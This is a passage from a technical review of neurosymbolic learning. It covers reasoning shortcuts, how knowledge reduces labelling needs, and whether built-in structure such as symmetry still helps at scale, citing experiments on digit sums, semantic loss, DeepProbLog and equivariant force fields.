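A thousand more pictures of the same two sums would leave both readings possible. Adding the example 0 + 0 = 0 rules out the shortcut, which would give 2 for that sum. If the data include every pair of digits, each digit d also appears with itself, and the sum d + d = 2d fixes its value, so only the correct reading remains.

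### The general formula and its four factors

The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues turns this kind of counting into a theorem. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, α a reading that converts it into the predicted combination, and β the rules, which derive the answer. The number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in A} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every}\ g \in S\} \;-\; 1$$

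where A contains the readings that the network can learn and S the combinations that occur in the training data. The sum counts the readings that always give the right answer, and subtracting 1 removes the correct one. The theorem assumes that the input determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine a single answer and that the rules are correct. It counts only deterministic shortcuts, which translate each combination in one fixed way.

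The formula contains three of the four factors that decide whether shortcuts exist: the knowledge β, the training data S and the network family A. If the knowledge defines the answer for two binary concepts as 2c₁ + c₂, each of the four values has only one explanation, so there are no shortcuts when all four occur. If it defines the answer as "c₁ or c₂", three combinations give the same answer. Every new combination in the training data adds a condition that a reading must meet. The fourth factor is the loss, because a training objective that scores more than the answers can eliminate readings that give correct answers.

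When the network can learn any reading and the data contain every combination, it can read each of the M combinations that share an answer as any of those M. That gives Mᴹ possibilities for each answer, and multiplying these across answers gives the number of readings that fit. Exclusive-or has two answers with two combinations each, so 2² × 2² = 16 readings fit, of which 15 are shortcuts. The driving rule has 1¹ × 3³ = 27. For sums of two digits from 0 to 9, the product is about 5 × 10⁷⁸. For example, a network that sees both images at once can read every pair of a 3 and a 5 as two 4s.

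These large numbers don't measure how likely a shortcut is. Training may find the correct reading among very many, and about half of van Krieken and colleagues' exclusive-or networks missed it when there was only one alternative.

Switching to another way of using the rules doesn't remove deterministic shortcuts. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks treat uncertain concepts differently, but when the concepts are certain, the same answer follows under all three. Marconato and colleagues prove that the three methods therefore have the same deterministic shortcuts.

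A network can also mix readings, for instance by giving the correct and the swapped reading a probability of 0.5 each. Under the theorem's assumptions, every such shortcut in a probabilistic method is a mixture of deterministic readings that fit, so if the formula gives zero, there are no mixed shortcuts either.

### What correct answers can guarantee

According to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, Yang, Wei and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low error on the answers does not in general imply a low error on the concepts. Their theorem uses a measure called knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that an answer rules out. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If the car stops in half the scenes, the average is 2. The highest possible value is 3, which would mean that every answer left exactly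 one combination.

Whenever the average is below the maximum, some answer has at least two explanations. A network can then assign probability 1 to the wrong one and still give the right answer. Its loss on the answers is zero, but its loss on the concepts is infinite (−log 0), because it gives the true concepts a probability of zero. The average is below the maximum for most useful rules. Sums of two digits, for example, have only 19 values for 100 pairs.

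The theorem shows that a bad network exists, not that training will find it. It also assumes that the network can learn any reading. With a more limited network, the result can be positive. A 2025 paper by He and Li shows that a task is learnable from answers exactly when the constraints leave one solution. If they leave several, the amount by which these disagree controls the error that remains with unlimited data. Suppose a network that can output only the digits 0 to 4 learns from 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix 0 and 1, but the other two leave 2, 3 and 4 in doubt, because the network could also read them as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2.

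In 2023, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth found a condition that is easier to check. It applies when the same classifier processes k separate objects, such as k digit images. The rule must give different answers for k copies of one concept and k copies of another. Addition of two digits meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums. Exclusive-or does not, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0. The condition holds again for three binary digits with a label for whether the number of 1s is odd, because 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 give different answers.

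Under this condition, as the error on the answers approaches zero, the error on the concepts is at most of the order of the k-th root of the answer error. Suppose a tenth of all images are 3s and the network reads them all as 5s. If the images in a pair are independent, 1% of the pairs consist of two 3s, and the network gets their sum wrong. A concept error of 10% therefore causes an answer error of at least 1%. For sums the answer error is higher, because the network also gets pairs with a single 3 wrong. Under other rules, it might get those mixed pairs right by luck.

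This argument needs identical objects to occur together. The dataset with only 0 + 1 and 0 + 2 has no such pairs, so it can have a shortcut even though addition meets the condition.

The number of examples that guarantees a concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many examples when each is a pair (k = 2) and sixteen times as many when each is a group of four (k = 4). These numbers are sufficient, but addition may need far fewer examples. The result assumes that some classifier in the network family makes no errors on the answers and that the family has limited complexity.

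### What the remedies remove

For tasks with two binary concepts, the formula gives the effect of several remedies. The table shows how many readings remain, including the correct one, when the data contain every combination of concept values.

| Remedy | Exclusive-or | Driving rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 27 |
| Concept labels for one combination | 8 | 9 |
| Reconstruction of the input | 4 | 6 |
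| Separate processing | 2 | 1 |
| Separate processing and concept labels for one combination | 1 | 1 |

The labelled combination is 0, 1 for exclusive-or and "pedestrian only" for driving.

**Concept labels** determine how a network interprets the concept combinations they cover. A network that processes the whole input at once can fit these labels and still misinterpret every unlabeled combination, so in the worst case people have to label all combinations. The driving benchmark BDD-OIA has 21 binary concepts, which allow about two million combinations. Each label covers many more combinations when the network processes objects separately, because a label for one image of a 3 then applies to 3s in every pair.

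A version that takes less labelling gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes, and classifies new inputs by their similarity to these. It can match the guarantee of full concept labels if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, which is doubtful for cluttered street scenes. A large pretrained model can also supply the labels, but this adds that model's mistakes.

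**Training on several tasks at once** leaves only the readings that fit all of them. In the small digit-sum example, the shortcut reads both 0 and 2 as 1. This gives the correct sum, but a product of 1 instead of 0, so training on both sums and products removes the shortcut. The developer has to collect a second set of labels and choose the tasks well. For the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, sums and products are not enough, because a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets both right. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues wrongly states that they leave only the correct reading. A third label for whether the first digit is larger would settle the order.

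**Reconstruction** requires the network to recreate the input from its predicted concepts and separate variables for style, such as handwriting. It rules out merged readings, because the network can't recreate two different things from the same concept. The shortcut in the digit-sum example fails because it reads both 0 and 2 as 1. Flipped and swapped readings pass because they lose no information. Reconstruction needs no extra labels, but it requires a second network, and a street scene is far harder to recreate than a digit. The proof also assumes that the network keeps concepts and style separate.

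**Separate processing** removes the most readings. For sums of two digits, it reduces their number from about 5 × 10⁷⁸ to 1, and in the 2023 tests by Marconato and colleagues it eliminated the shortcuts on complete digit-sum data. It works only if the developer can divide the input into objects. Digit images are already divided, but a dashcam image needs an object detector, which makes its own errors. Separate processing also doesn't help when the data leave out important combinations, as the two-sum example shows.

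A developer can also leave the shortcut in place and rename the concepts afterwards. If a few labelled images show that a network has flipped 0 and 1, swapping the two names fixes the error. This doesn't work for merged concepts, because renaming can't separate a pedestrian from a red light if the network gives both the same output.

**Models that signal their uncertainty** show the user which concepts are affected by shortcuts, though they don't remove the shortcuts. The bears method trains several networks to get the answers right while pushing them towards different readings of the concepts, then averages their predictions. If one network labels every pedestrian as a red light and another does the reverse, the average is uncertain about both concepts. If the networks agree on green lights, the average is confident about those. The developer can then label a few examples of the uncertain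 concepts.

Ordinary training doesn't reward this uncertainty, so something extra has to encourage it. Marconato and colleagues prove that with probabilistic methods, a mixture of readings that fit has the same loss as each reading alone. Fuzzy logic can penalise the mixture. If "red light" and "pedestrian" each have a truth value of 0.5, the product version of "or" gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, while choosing either one with certainty gives 1.

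Ensembles of 5 to 10 networks have been enough in practice, but training them takes several times the compute of training one network. Agreement between the networks doesn't rule out a shortcut, because they can all learn the same one. Neurosymbolic diffusion models use only one network but need several passes for each prediction.

### Finding shortcuts with a constraint solver

Developers can look for shortcuts before training a model. An earlier tool, countrss, estimates how many a task has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) instead uses a constraint solver to check whether any exist. The developer lists the kinds of input, the possible labels and the rules, and the solver searches for a reading that satisfies the rules but differs from the intended one. For the sums 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, it would find the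 shortcut that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1. If a completed search finds no shortcut, this proves that the rules allow only the intended reading.

A quicker test is to exchange two labels and check whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut, but there can also be a shortcut when every such exchange breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three symbols, where the second must be one more than the first and the third one more than the second, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two labels breaks a rule, yet 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy the rules, just as the intended 0, 1, 2 does.

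No shortcut test is likely to be fast for every set of rules. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as showing that an arbitrary logical formula has no solution. On eight benchmarks, their searches took about half a second or less, but they stopped after 10,000 readings. The table shows five of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Shortcuts if labels may repeat | Shortcuts if each label is used once | Labels added by repair |
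|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits 0 to 4, four pairs only | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Visual logic (CLE4EVR) | At least 10,000 | 5,759 | Failed |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |

The zero in the third column applies only if something forces the network to use each label once. Training on sums alone doesn't do this. The figures for visual logic and driving come from a handful of artificial examples, so the full datasets may allow fewer shortcuts.

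The solver's list of readings also shows which concept labels would be most useful. Suppose four symbols stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, the first and last add up to 3, and so do the middle two. Eight readings fit. Learning that the first symbol is 0 leaves two, and then learning the second symbol leaves one. In general, with k shortcuts and r possible labels, identifying the correct reading takes at least log(k + 1)/log r labels, rounded up. Here k = 7 and r = 4, which gives log 8/log 4 = 1.5, so at least two labels are needed.

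The repair method in the last column repeatedly picks a shortcut and fixes one label that the shortcut gets wrong. For driving, it had to fix all 21 labels, which amounts to labelling every concept. Takemura and colleagues link a failure on another driving benchmark, SDD-OIA, to the difficulty of finding the smallest repair. That explanation is unconvincing because their method doesn't need the smallest repair. Each step fixes a new label, and fixing all of them leaves only the intended reading, so the method should have finished within 21 steps.

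## Experiments with few or partial labels

Theorems can't predict how many labels a piece of knowledge will save on a particular dataset, so researchers measure this by experiment. They remove labels, or replace them with indirect ones, and then train networks with and without the knowledge on the resulting data.

### Semantic loss with 100 labelled digits

In a 2018 conference paper, Xu and colleagues introduced the semantic loss and reported a founding result that is now mainly of historical interest. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and kept the labels of only 100 or 1,000 training images. The only background knowledge was that each image belongs to exactly one class, and the semantic loss applied this rule to the unlabelled images. The table shows average test accuracy.

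| Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, labelled images only | 78.5% | 94.3% |
| Self-training (the network learns from its own confident guesses) | 72.6% | 87.4% |
| Penalty on uncertain predictions, no logical rule | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Semantic loss | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Ladder network, the best method of the time | 98.9% | 99.2% |

With 100 labels, the semantic loss raised accuracy by 19.9 percentage points. But a penalty on uncertain predictions raised it by 17.8 points without any logic, so most of the gain came from training the network to predict confidently on unlabelled images. The rule that exactly one class applies added little information, since a classifier's usual output layer already assumes it. With all the labels, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

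On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the semantic loss reached 86.7% accuracy with 100 labels, compared with 81.5% for the ladder network and 69.5% for the plain one. With 500 labels it reached 89.5%, close to the 89.9% that the plain network reached with every label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 81.8% with 4,000 labels, but this was a single run. Xu and colleagues noted that another method had already beaten their CIFAR-10 result by about five points.

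The plain network was a weak baseline because the MNIST test followed a convention that forbids using the arrangement of the pixels, which rules out convolutional layers. According to *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016), a convolutional network trained on only 100 labelled digits was 94.6% accurate. Building in the symmetry under shifts therefore added about 16 points over the plain network without any added rule, although the two networks also differed in other ways. Two penalties on unlabelled images, one of them for predicting more than one class, raised the convolutional network's accuracy to 99.5%.

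The figure of 100 labels also understates what the experiment used. Xu and colleagues set aside 10,000 images for validation, and developers normally use the labels of such images to choose training settings, which a project with only 100 labels could not do.

Xu and colleagues also tested more informative rules on fully labelled training data. In one task, a network trained on 960 examples had to find the shortest path through a 4 by 4 grid. The rule that the output must be a path raised the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. In the other task, a network had to rank four types of sushi by a person's preferences, and the rule that the output must be a ranking raised the share from 1.0% to 13.6%. The share of correct individual labels fell by about three percentage points in both tasks. The rules supplied information that the networks had not learned from the labels, though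 Xu and colleagues deliberately used simple networks.

### Learning digits from their sums

The other founding result is DeepProbLog's digit addition experiment, in which the system learns from pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. Manhaeve and colleagues published learning curves in 2018, and an extended version, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), gives the accuracies. The baseline was a convolutional network that classified each pair directly by its sum.

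| Task | Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Sum of two digits | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| Sum of two digits | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Sum of two two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Sum of two two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Sum of two two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |

When adding single digits, DeepProbLog with 3,000 examples was almost as accurate as the plain network with 30,000. DeepProbLog only has to tell ten digits apart, while the plain network has to learn the sums of 100 pairs of digits. Two-digit numbers form 10,000 pairs, and the plain network learned almost nothing from 1,500 examples of these. A digit classifier trained on 30,000 single-digit sums got 93.4% of the sums of two-digit numbers right without further training.

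DeepProbLog was also more robust to wrong labels. When random numbers replaced 60% of the sums in the large single-digit dataset, its accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 52.7% for the plain network. With 80% replaced, its accuracy fell to 46.4%, but a version whose program allowed for random labels reached 73.2%.

The comparison shows that background knowledge of addition is very useful when the only labels are sums, but not that collecting sums is a good way to train a digit classifier. The convolutional network from 2016 recognised 94.6% of digits after training on 100 labelled ones, so it would get about 0.946² = 89% of sums right. DeepProbLog got 67% right after training on 300 sums. The networks and training settings differ, but the calculation suggests that indirect labels save work only if they are much easier to collect than direct ones.

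Learning from few indirect labels was also unreliable. With 300 sums, accuracy varied by about 25 points from run to run. In another test, each training example was a picture of two different coins labelled "same" or "different", and two networks had to learn to recognise heads and tails. This task has the same kind of shortcut as exclusive-or, because both networks can swap heads and tails and still fit the labels. The networks learned the intended reading in 11 of 100 runs, another reading that fitted the labels in 33, and no fitting reading in 56.

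A few direct labels changed this. When ten examples also had a label for the side one of the coins showed, 92% of runs found the intended reading. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports a similar benefit from labelled prototypes. On two benchmarks designed to provoke shortcuts, networks with prototypes avoided the shortcuts and usually predicted the final answers at least as well as networks without them.

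### Random tasks with known rules

Digit addition is one task with one rule, so it can't show which kinds of rule help. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) describes NeSySy, a program that generates new tasks and lets the user choose how strict the rules are.

In the main experiments, a task has ten numbers as input and 15 yes-or-no labels as output. NeSySy generates a random rule made of clauses, such as "label 2 is false, or label 5 is true, or label 9 is true". Each such clause excludes one eighth of all label combinations. With two clauses per label, the hardest setting for the plain network, the rule has 30 clauses and permits roughly 2% of the 32,768 combinations. A randomly initialised network, trained to give varied outputs, then labels random inputs. If its labels break the rule, a solver either replaces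 them with the nearest permitted combination or discards the example.

Buleshnyi and colleagues compared four learners. The first is a plain network that predicts each label separately. The second is the same network with solver repair. The third adds a constraint layer that corrects the labels one at a time in a fixed order, and trains the network together with that layer. The fourth is a sequence model that is not given the rule and predicts each label taking into account those it has already predicted.

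The table shows the gain over the plain network in percentage points, with standard errors over 25 runs. An answer counts as correct only if all 15 labels are right.

| Training examples | Solver repair | Trained constraint layer | Sequence model without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5.3 ± 0.9 | +0.8 ± 0.9 | +8.4 ± 3.4 |
| 400 | +6.1 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 1.2 | +9.4 ± 1.6 |
| 4,000 | +2.9 ± 0.3 | −0.6 ± 0.9 | +6.1 ± 0.3 |
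| 8,000 | +2.4 ± 0.3 | −0.9 ± 0.9 | +4.8 ± 0.3 |
| 16,000 | +1.7 ± 0.3 | −1.3 ± 0.6 | +3.9 ± 0.5 |

The largest size must contain a mistake, because the paper describes a dataset of 20,000 examples with 70% for training, which is 14,000.

Solver repair helped most when examples were scarce, as the claim about data predicts. The rules in these tasks are always true, so repair could not have lowered accuracy, and the experiment can only show how much it helped. Repair may also have had an advantage in the comparison of stricter and looser rules, because NeSySy used the same operation to create the labels. A learner that imitates the hidden network and then repairs its output is copying the process that produced the data.

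The trained constraint layer used the same rule but gained almost nothing. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect this is because it corrects one label at a time, which may not lead to the nearest permitted output. With two clauses per output, a similar layer for tasks with numerical outputs raised the average error by 38%, while solver repair lowered it by about 3%. For stricter rules, the layer's preparation step took too long to finish.

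The sequence model did best at every size. On a separate set of tasks with two clauses per label, it broke the rule on 1.1% of inputs, compared with 10.5% for the plain network. It could learn the rule from the data because every training example listed all 15 labels, and the combinations showed what the rule permitted. Part of the benefit usually credited to rules may therefore come from dropping the assumption that labels are independent. A sequence model would have less to learn from if most labels were missing, which is when a written rule should be most useful. Buleshnyi and colleagues propose adding solver repair to the sequence model but haven't tested the combination.

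The gains from repair and from the sequence model also depended on how strict the rules were. They were largest at two clauses per label and about half as large at four. Very strict rules allow few combinations of labels. With four clauses per label, 3,000 generated examples contained only about 15 different combinations, which a plain network can learn to recognise.

How NeSySy made the data obey the rule mattered even more than the choice of learner. In one comparison, the plain network was 91% accurate when NeSySy discarded the examples that broke the rule and 71% accurate when it repaired them. A benchmark can therefore make a task much easier or harder without changing the type of rule.

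To test learning from indirect labels, Buleshnyi and colleagues hid the individual outputs and gave the learners only a yes-or-no label for whether those outputs satisfied the rule. They compared a new implementation of DeepProbLog with a plain network that predicted the label directly. The two performed about equally well when the rule was very loose or very strict, and DeepProbLog did better in between. When a deeper network generated the data, the plain network performed worse, while DeepProbLog's performance hardly changed.

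DeepProbLog's advantage also depended on network capacity. With 30,000 examples, it was clearly better than the plain network when both had few layers, but the difference largely disappeared as the number of layers rose to five. A larger network could apparently learn the relation between input and answer without the rule. This comparison covers only the final answers, so DeepProbLog may still have been better or worse at recovering the hidden outputs. The study also leaves out penalty methods such as the semantic loss.

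### The value of a single piece of knowledge

The rules in NeSySy always hold for the data, but in practice knowledge may be partly wrong, and developers may have to choose which pieces to pay for. Yang and Ren's *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning* (2020), which predates their work on approximate formulas, proposed a way to measure how much each piece contributes.

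The difficulty is that pieces overlap, so the gain from one depends on which others the network already has. Yang and Ren use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly. It adds the N pieces in every possible order and averages the gain at the moment when piece K joins:

$$\phi(K) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[V(\text{earlier pieces and } K) - V(\text{earlier pieces})\big]$$

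Here V is the improvement in test accuracy from a set of pieces.

In one experiment, a network was trained on MNIST with 100 labelled images, and the semantic loss was used to add three pieces of knowledge about the unlabelled ones. The first was the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. The other two were whether each image's digit was between 0 and 3, and whether it was between 0 and 6. The network's accuracy was 83.7% without this knowledge and 97.8% with all three pieces.

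The "0 to 3" piece raised accuracy by 8.5 points when added first, 6.7 points after the one-class rule, 0.8 points after the "0 to 6" piece, and 0.9 points when added last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its Shapley value is (2 × 8.5 + 6.7 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.9)/6 = 4.4 points. The same calculation with the other published accuracies gives the rest of the table, in percentage points.

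| Knowledge | Gain on its own | Shapley value | Shapley value with errors in "0 to 6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one class | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Digit is 0 to 3, or not | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Digit is 0 to 6, or not | 12.8 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

For the last column, Yang and Ren gave the network the wrong "0 to 6" statement for 10% of the unlabelled images. That piece of knowledge lost about a sixth of its value but still contributed more than the other two, which were entirely correct. A partly wrong piece of knowledge can therefore help more than a correct one, at least when it is applied as a penalty that the labels can outweigh.

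The value of a piece of knowledge depends on more than how much it narrows down the answer. The "0 to 3" statement carries slightly more information than the "0 to 6" statement because it splits the ten digits, which are about equally common, more evenly. Yet it contributed only about half as much. A plausible explanation is that the "0 to 6" statement separates digits that the network often confuses, such as 4 and 9.

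These figures support the claim about data less strongly than they seem to. Somebody has to look at each of nearly 60,000 images to state whether its digit is between 0 and 6, so these statements are weak labels. Only the one-class rule is knowledge that existed before the data. In a second test on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 labelled images, statements about whether each picture showed an animal or a mammal also contributed more than the one-class rule.

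The one-class rule added 3.5 points here, compared with 19.9 for Xu and colleagues, who used the same dataset, loss and number of labels. Yang and Ren say they followed the earlier training setup, but their network was slightly smaller and started from a higher baseline. The gap suggests that the value of a rule depends heavily on training details. The method also takes a lot of computation, because an exact calculation requires training a network for every combination of pieces. With 20 pieces, that is more than a million networks, so Yang and Ren propose randomly sampling the possible orders.

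### Advice coded by a language model

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the knowledge in a formal language themselves. In *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025) had the language model GPT-4o do this. They studied imitation learning, in which a network learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. Here the expert also describes the strategy in ordinary English, and GPT-4o turns the description into a small program with adjustable numbers. Training then sets those numbers from the demonstrations.

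For a car-racing game, the advice included the instruction to steer less at high speed. GPT-4o translated it into

$$\text{steering} = w \times (\text{target heading} - \text{current heading}) \times (1 - \text{speed})$$

where speed lies between 0 and 1. The demonstrations have to determine only the number w, whereas a standard network would have to discover the whole relationship from them.

In a game about landing a spacecraft, GPT-4o's program had 15 adjustable parameters. With the same demonstrations, it succeeded at least 20 percentage points more often than a standard network of similar size and at least 7 points more often than one with 25 times as many parameters. With ten demonstrations, it landed successfully 89% of the time, as often as the expert. In the racing game, it drove well after two demonstrations, and after ten it scored 922 points, slightly more than the 914 scored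 by the person who had supplied them.

The datasets are larger than the number of demonstrations suggests. A landing takes about 200 steps, each with its own action to copy, so ten landings contain about 2,000 labelled actions.

The landing game was also an unusually favourable test. The expert was a short program, and Zhu and colleagues wrote the advice by describing that program, so GPT-4o received an outline of the correct answer and had to leave only the numbers open. The racing game is a more convincing test because a person drove the car and described a strategy without knowing the game's exact physics.

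Two further tests help explain the gain. A program that a researcher wrote from the same advice performed about as well as GPT-4o's, so the language model mainly saved programming work. When training started from random numbers instead of GPT-4o's rough guesses, the success rate in the landing game fell from 89% to 70%, because the guesses also contained knowledge, such as whether one quantity should rise or fall with another. Zhu and colleagues compared their method only with standard networks, not with other methods for learning from few demonstrations.

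### Pretrained models as the baseline

Almost all the networks in these experiments started from random weights. A developer with few labels today would more often start from a model pretrained on millions of images or a large body of text. The general features it has learned may make a rule unnecessary, so a pretrained model is often the fairer baseline.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, show how much pretrained models change image classification. On CIFAR-10, they trained only a simple classifier on top of two pretrained models, using a limited number of labels, and reached 85.0% and 91.7% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the semantic loss with 4,000 labels. They then tested six harder datasets, including satellite pictures and medical scans, with 1 to 80 labels per class. Adjusting a small part of a pretrained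 model on the labelled images alone often matched four methods that also used unlabelled images.

This matters for the semantic loss because its one-class rule relies on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues didn't test logical rules, so their results don't show that the gain from 2018 would disappear. They found that unlabelled images could still help considerably if several pretrained models labelled them together.

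Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. On five tasks, they tested two ways of recognising the concepts from which a program then derives the answer. In Scallop and ISED, two systems related to DeepProbLog, a network learns the concepts from the final answers. The other approach gave a pretrained model two to nine examples in its prompt and no further training.

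| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Family relations in a text | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Questions about a picture of objects | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Plant species from a leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% |

The result is mixed, but the prompted models were less far behind on digits than their scores suggest. The model that got 86% of five-digit sums right had to recognise about 97% of the digits, and it did so after five examples. The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores generally rose with size. Three versions of one model, with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters, got 8%, 60% and 79% of the sums right. Current models would probably do better on the handwriting tasks.

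Shortcuts may explain part of the trained systems' lead on leaves. The program identifies the species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture, which are often hard to see in the photographs. Stein and colleagues showed ten people leaves that Scallop had classified correctly and a prompted model had not. They rejected Scallop's description in about 60% of their answers about edge and shape, although agreement between them was weak. Scallop had apparently learned whichever descriptions led to the right species.

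The comparison doesn't show how many labels knowledge saves, because the two approaches used different kinds and numbers of labels. The prompts contained a few directly labelled concepts, while the trained systems learned from training sets labelled only with answers. A fairer test would give both the same amount of labelling and include a pretrained model adjusted on those labels. Stein and colleagues expect such adjustment to work better than prompting in specialised fields that are rare in the pretraining data. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (2026) mentions only in its conclusion that pretrained language models could be used to infer the hidden labels.

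On the family-relations task, Stein and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason to the answer without a program. It was less accurate than the version with a program, which stayed accurate as the questions required more steps. The kinship rules therefore still improved the pretrained model's reasoning, although they no longer replaced labels because the model could already read the text.

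## Whether built-in knowledge still pays in large models and datasets

Pretrained models are a problem for informed machine learning because they have already learned much of what a developer might otherwise build in. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the general form of this objection in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) summarise his argument that models with built-in structure often lose to general ones in the long run, because general models can learn that structure themselves at a large enough scale. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) add in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* that built-in knowledge often has to be redesigned for each problem, while a general method can be reused and may find solutions no expert would have thought of.

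The opposing argument is that training narrows down a set of candidate functions, so a model that starts with fewer wrong candidates may need less training however much data there is. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, make this argument but treat the question as an empirical one. To test it, researchers train models of many sizes and measure how the error L falls as the amount of computation C grows. The results often follow a power law,

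$$L(C) = F\,C^{-\gamma}$$

where F sets the level of the curve and γ sets how fast the error falls. If knowledge lowers only F, the informed model keeps the same relative lead at every scale. If knowledge raises γ, the lead grows. The general model can overtake only if its own γ is larger. For example, a general model with F = 2 and γ = 0.3 overtakes an informed one with F = 1 and γ = 0.2 when C reaches about 1,000.

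### Logical rules in larger networks

In *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, Ledaguenel and colleagues varied the size of the network and kept the datasets fixed, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of pictures, such as "crocodile", grouped into 20 superclasses, such as "reptile", and the network had to predict all 120 labels. For ImageNet, they sampled 100 classes and added the broader classes above them, which left 271 labels after pruning. The rules stated which classes contain others and which exclude each other.

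The experiments compared four methods at each network size: training without the rules, adding the semantic loss as a penalty, conditioning on the rules in both training and prediction, and conditioning on them only at prediction. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right. On all three tasks, the two conditioning methods were clearly more accurate than the other two. The gain shrank as the networks grew but levelled off above zero.

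Most of the gain came from using the rules in the prediction step. Using them in training as well made the networks learn faster, but this advantage peaked in the first few passes through the data and then mostly disappeared. It was also smaller in larger networks.

The gain from conditioning declines with size because more accurate networks leave fewer violations to correct. With the same weights, conditioning changes only the outputs that break a rule. If a plain network breaks a rule on 4% of the pictures, conditioning can raise its accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The no-harm proposition rules out a negative gain, so the informative result is that the gain stayed above zero.

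That result is less impressive given its baseline, a plain network that thresholded each label separately. An ordinary digit classifier already assumes that exactly one class applies. For CIFAR-100, an ordinary classifier could choose one of the 100 classes and look up its superclass, so it would never break the hierarchy. The comparison includes no such classifier, so the lasting gain may partly reflect how poorly separate predictions suit these tasks.

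The experiment also doesn't show the effect of more data. In the random tasks of Buleshnyi and colleagues, solver repair helped less when there was more data.

### Atomic forces from a few hundred structures

Much of the evidence on symmetry comes from chemistry. To simulate how a material behaves, researchers need the force on every atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train networks to predict the forces from the atoms' positions. If a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it.

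In *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*, Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021) introduced NequIP, a network whose layers obey this symmetry exactly. They trained it on 133 structures of water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier network trained on 133,500. NequIP's force errors were 54% to 76% lower, but its energy errors were 1.7 to 16 times as high. When they gave the energies more weight in training, NequIP's energy errors fell but stayed above DeepMD's, and its force errors were no longer lower than DeepMD's for three of the four kinds of sample.

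The training set was also larger than the figure of 133 suggests, because a structure with N atoms supplies 3N force components and one energy. At 100 atoms each, 133 structures would contain about 40,000 labels, though DeepMD still had a thousand times as many structures.

Because the two networks differed in many ways, Batzner and colleagues also ran a control version of NequIP without equivariant features, which used only the distances between atoms. With 1,000 structures of aspirin, the control's force error was about five times that of the full network. On liquid water, the full network's error also fell faster than the control's as the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 structures. This surprised them, because other methods had usually differed in the size of their errors but not in how fast those errors fell with more data.

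The control also obeyed the symmetry, because distances don't change when a molecule rotates. The experiment therefore doesn't compare a symmetric network with an unconstrained one. It shows that it helps to pass directions from layer to layer in equivariant form instead of reducing everything to distances at the start.

### How far augmentation closes the gap

Brehmer and colleagues compared an equivariant network with an unconstrained one of similar design. The unconstrained network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Both had to predict how three to ten rigid objects move as they fall and collide in a physics simulator.

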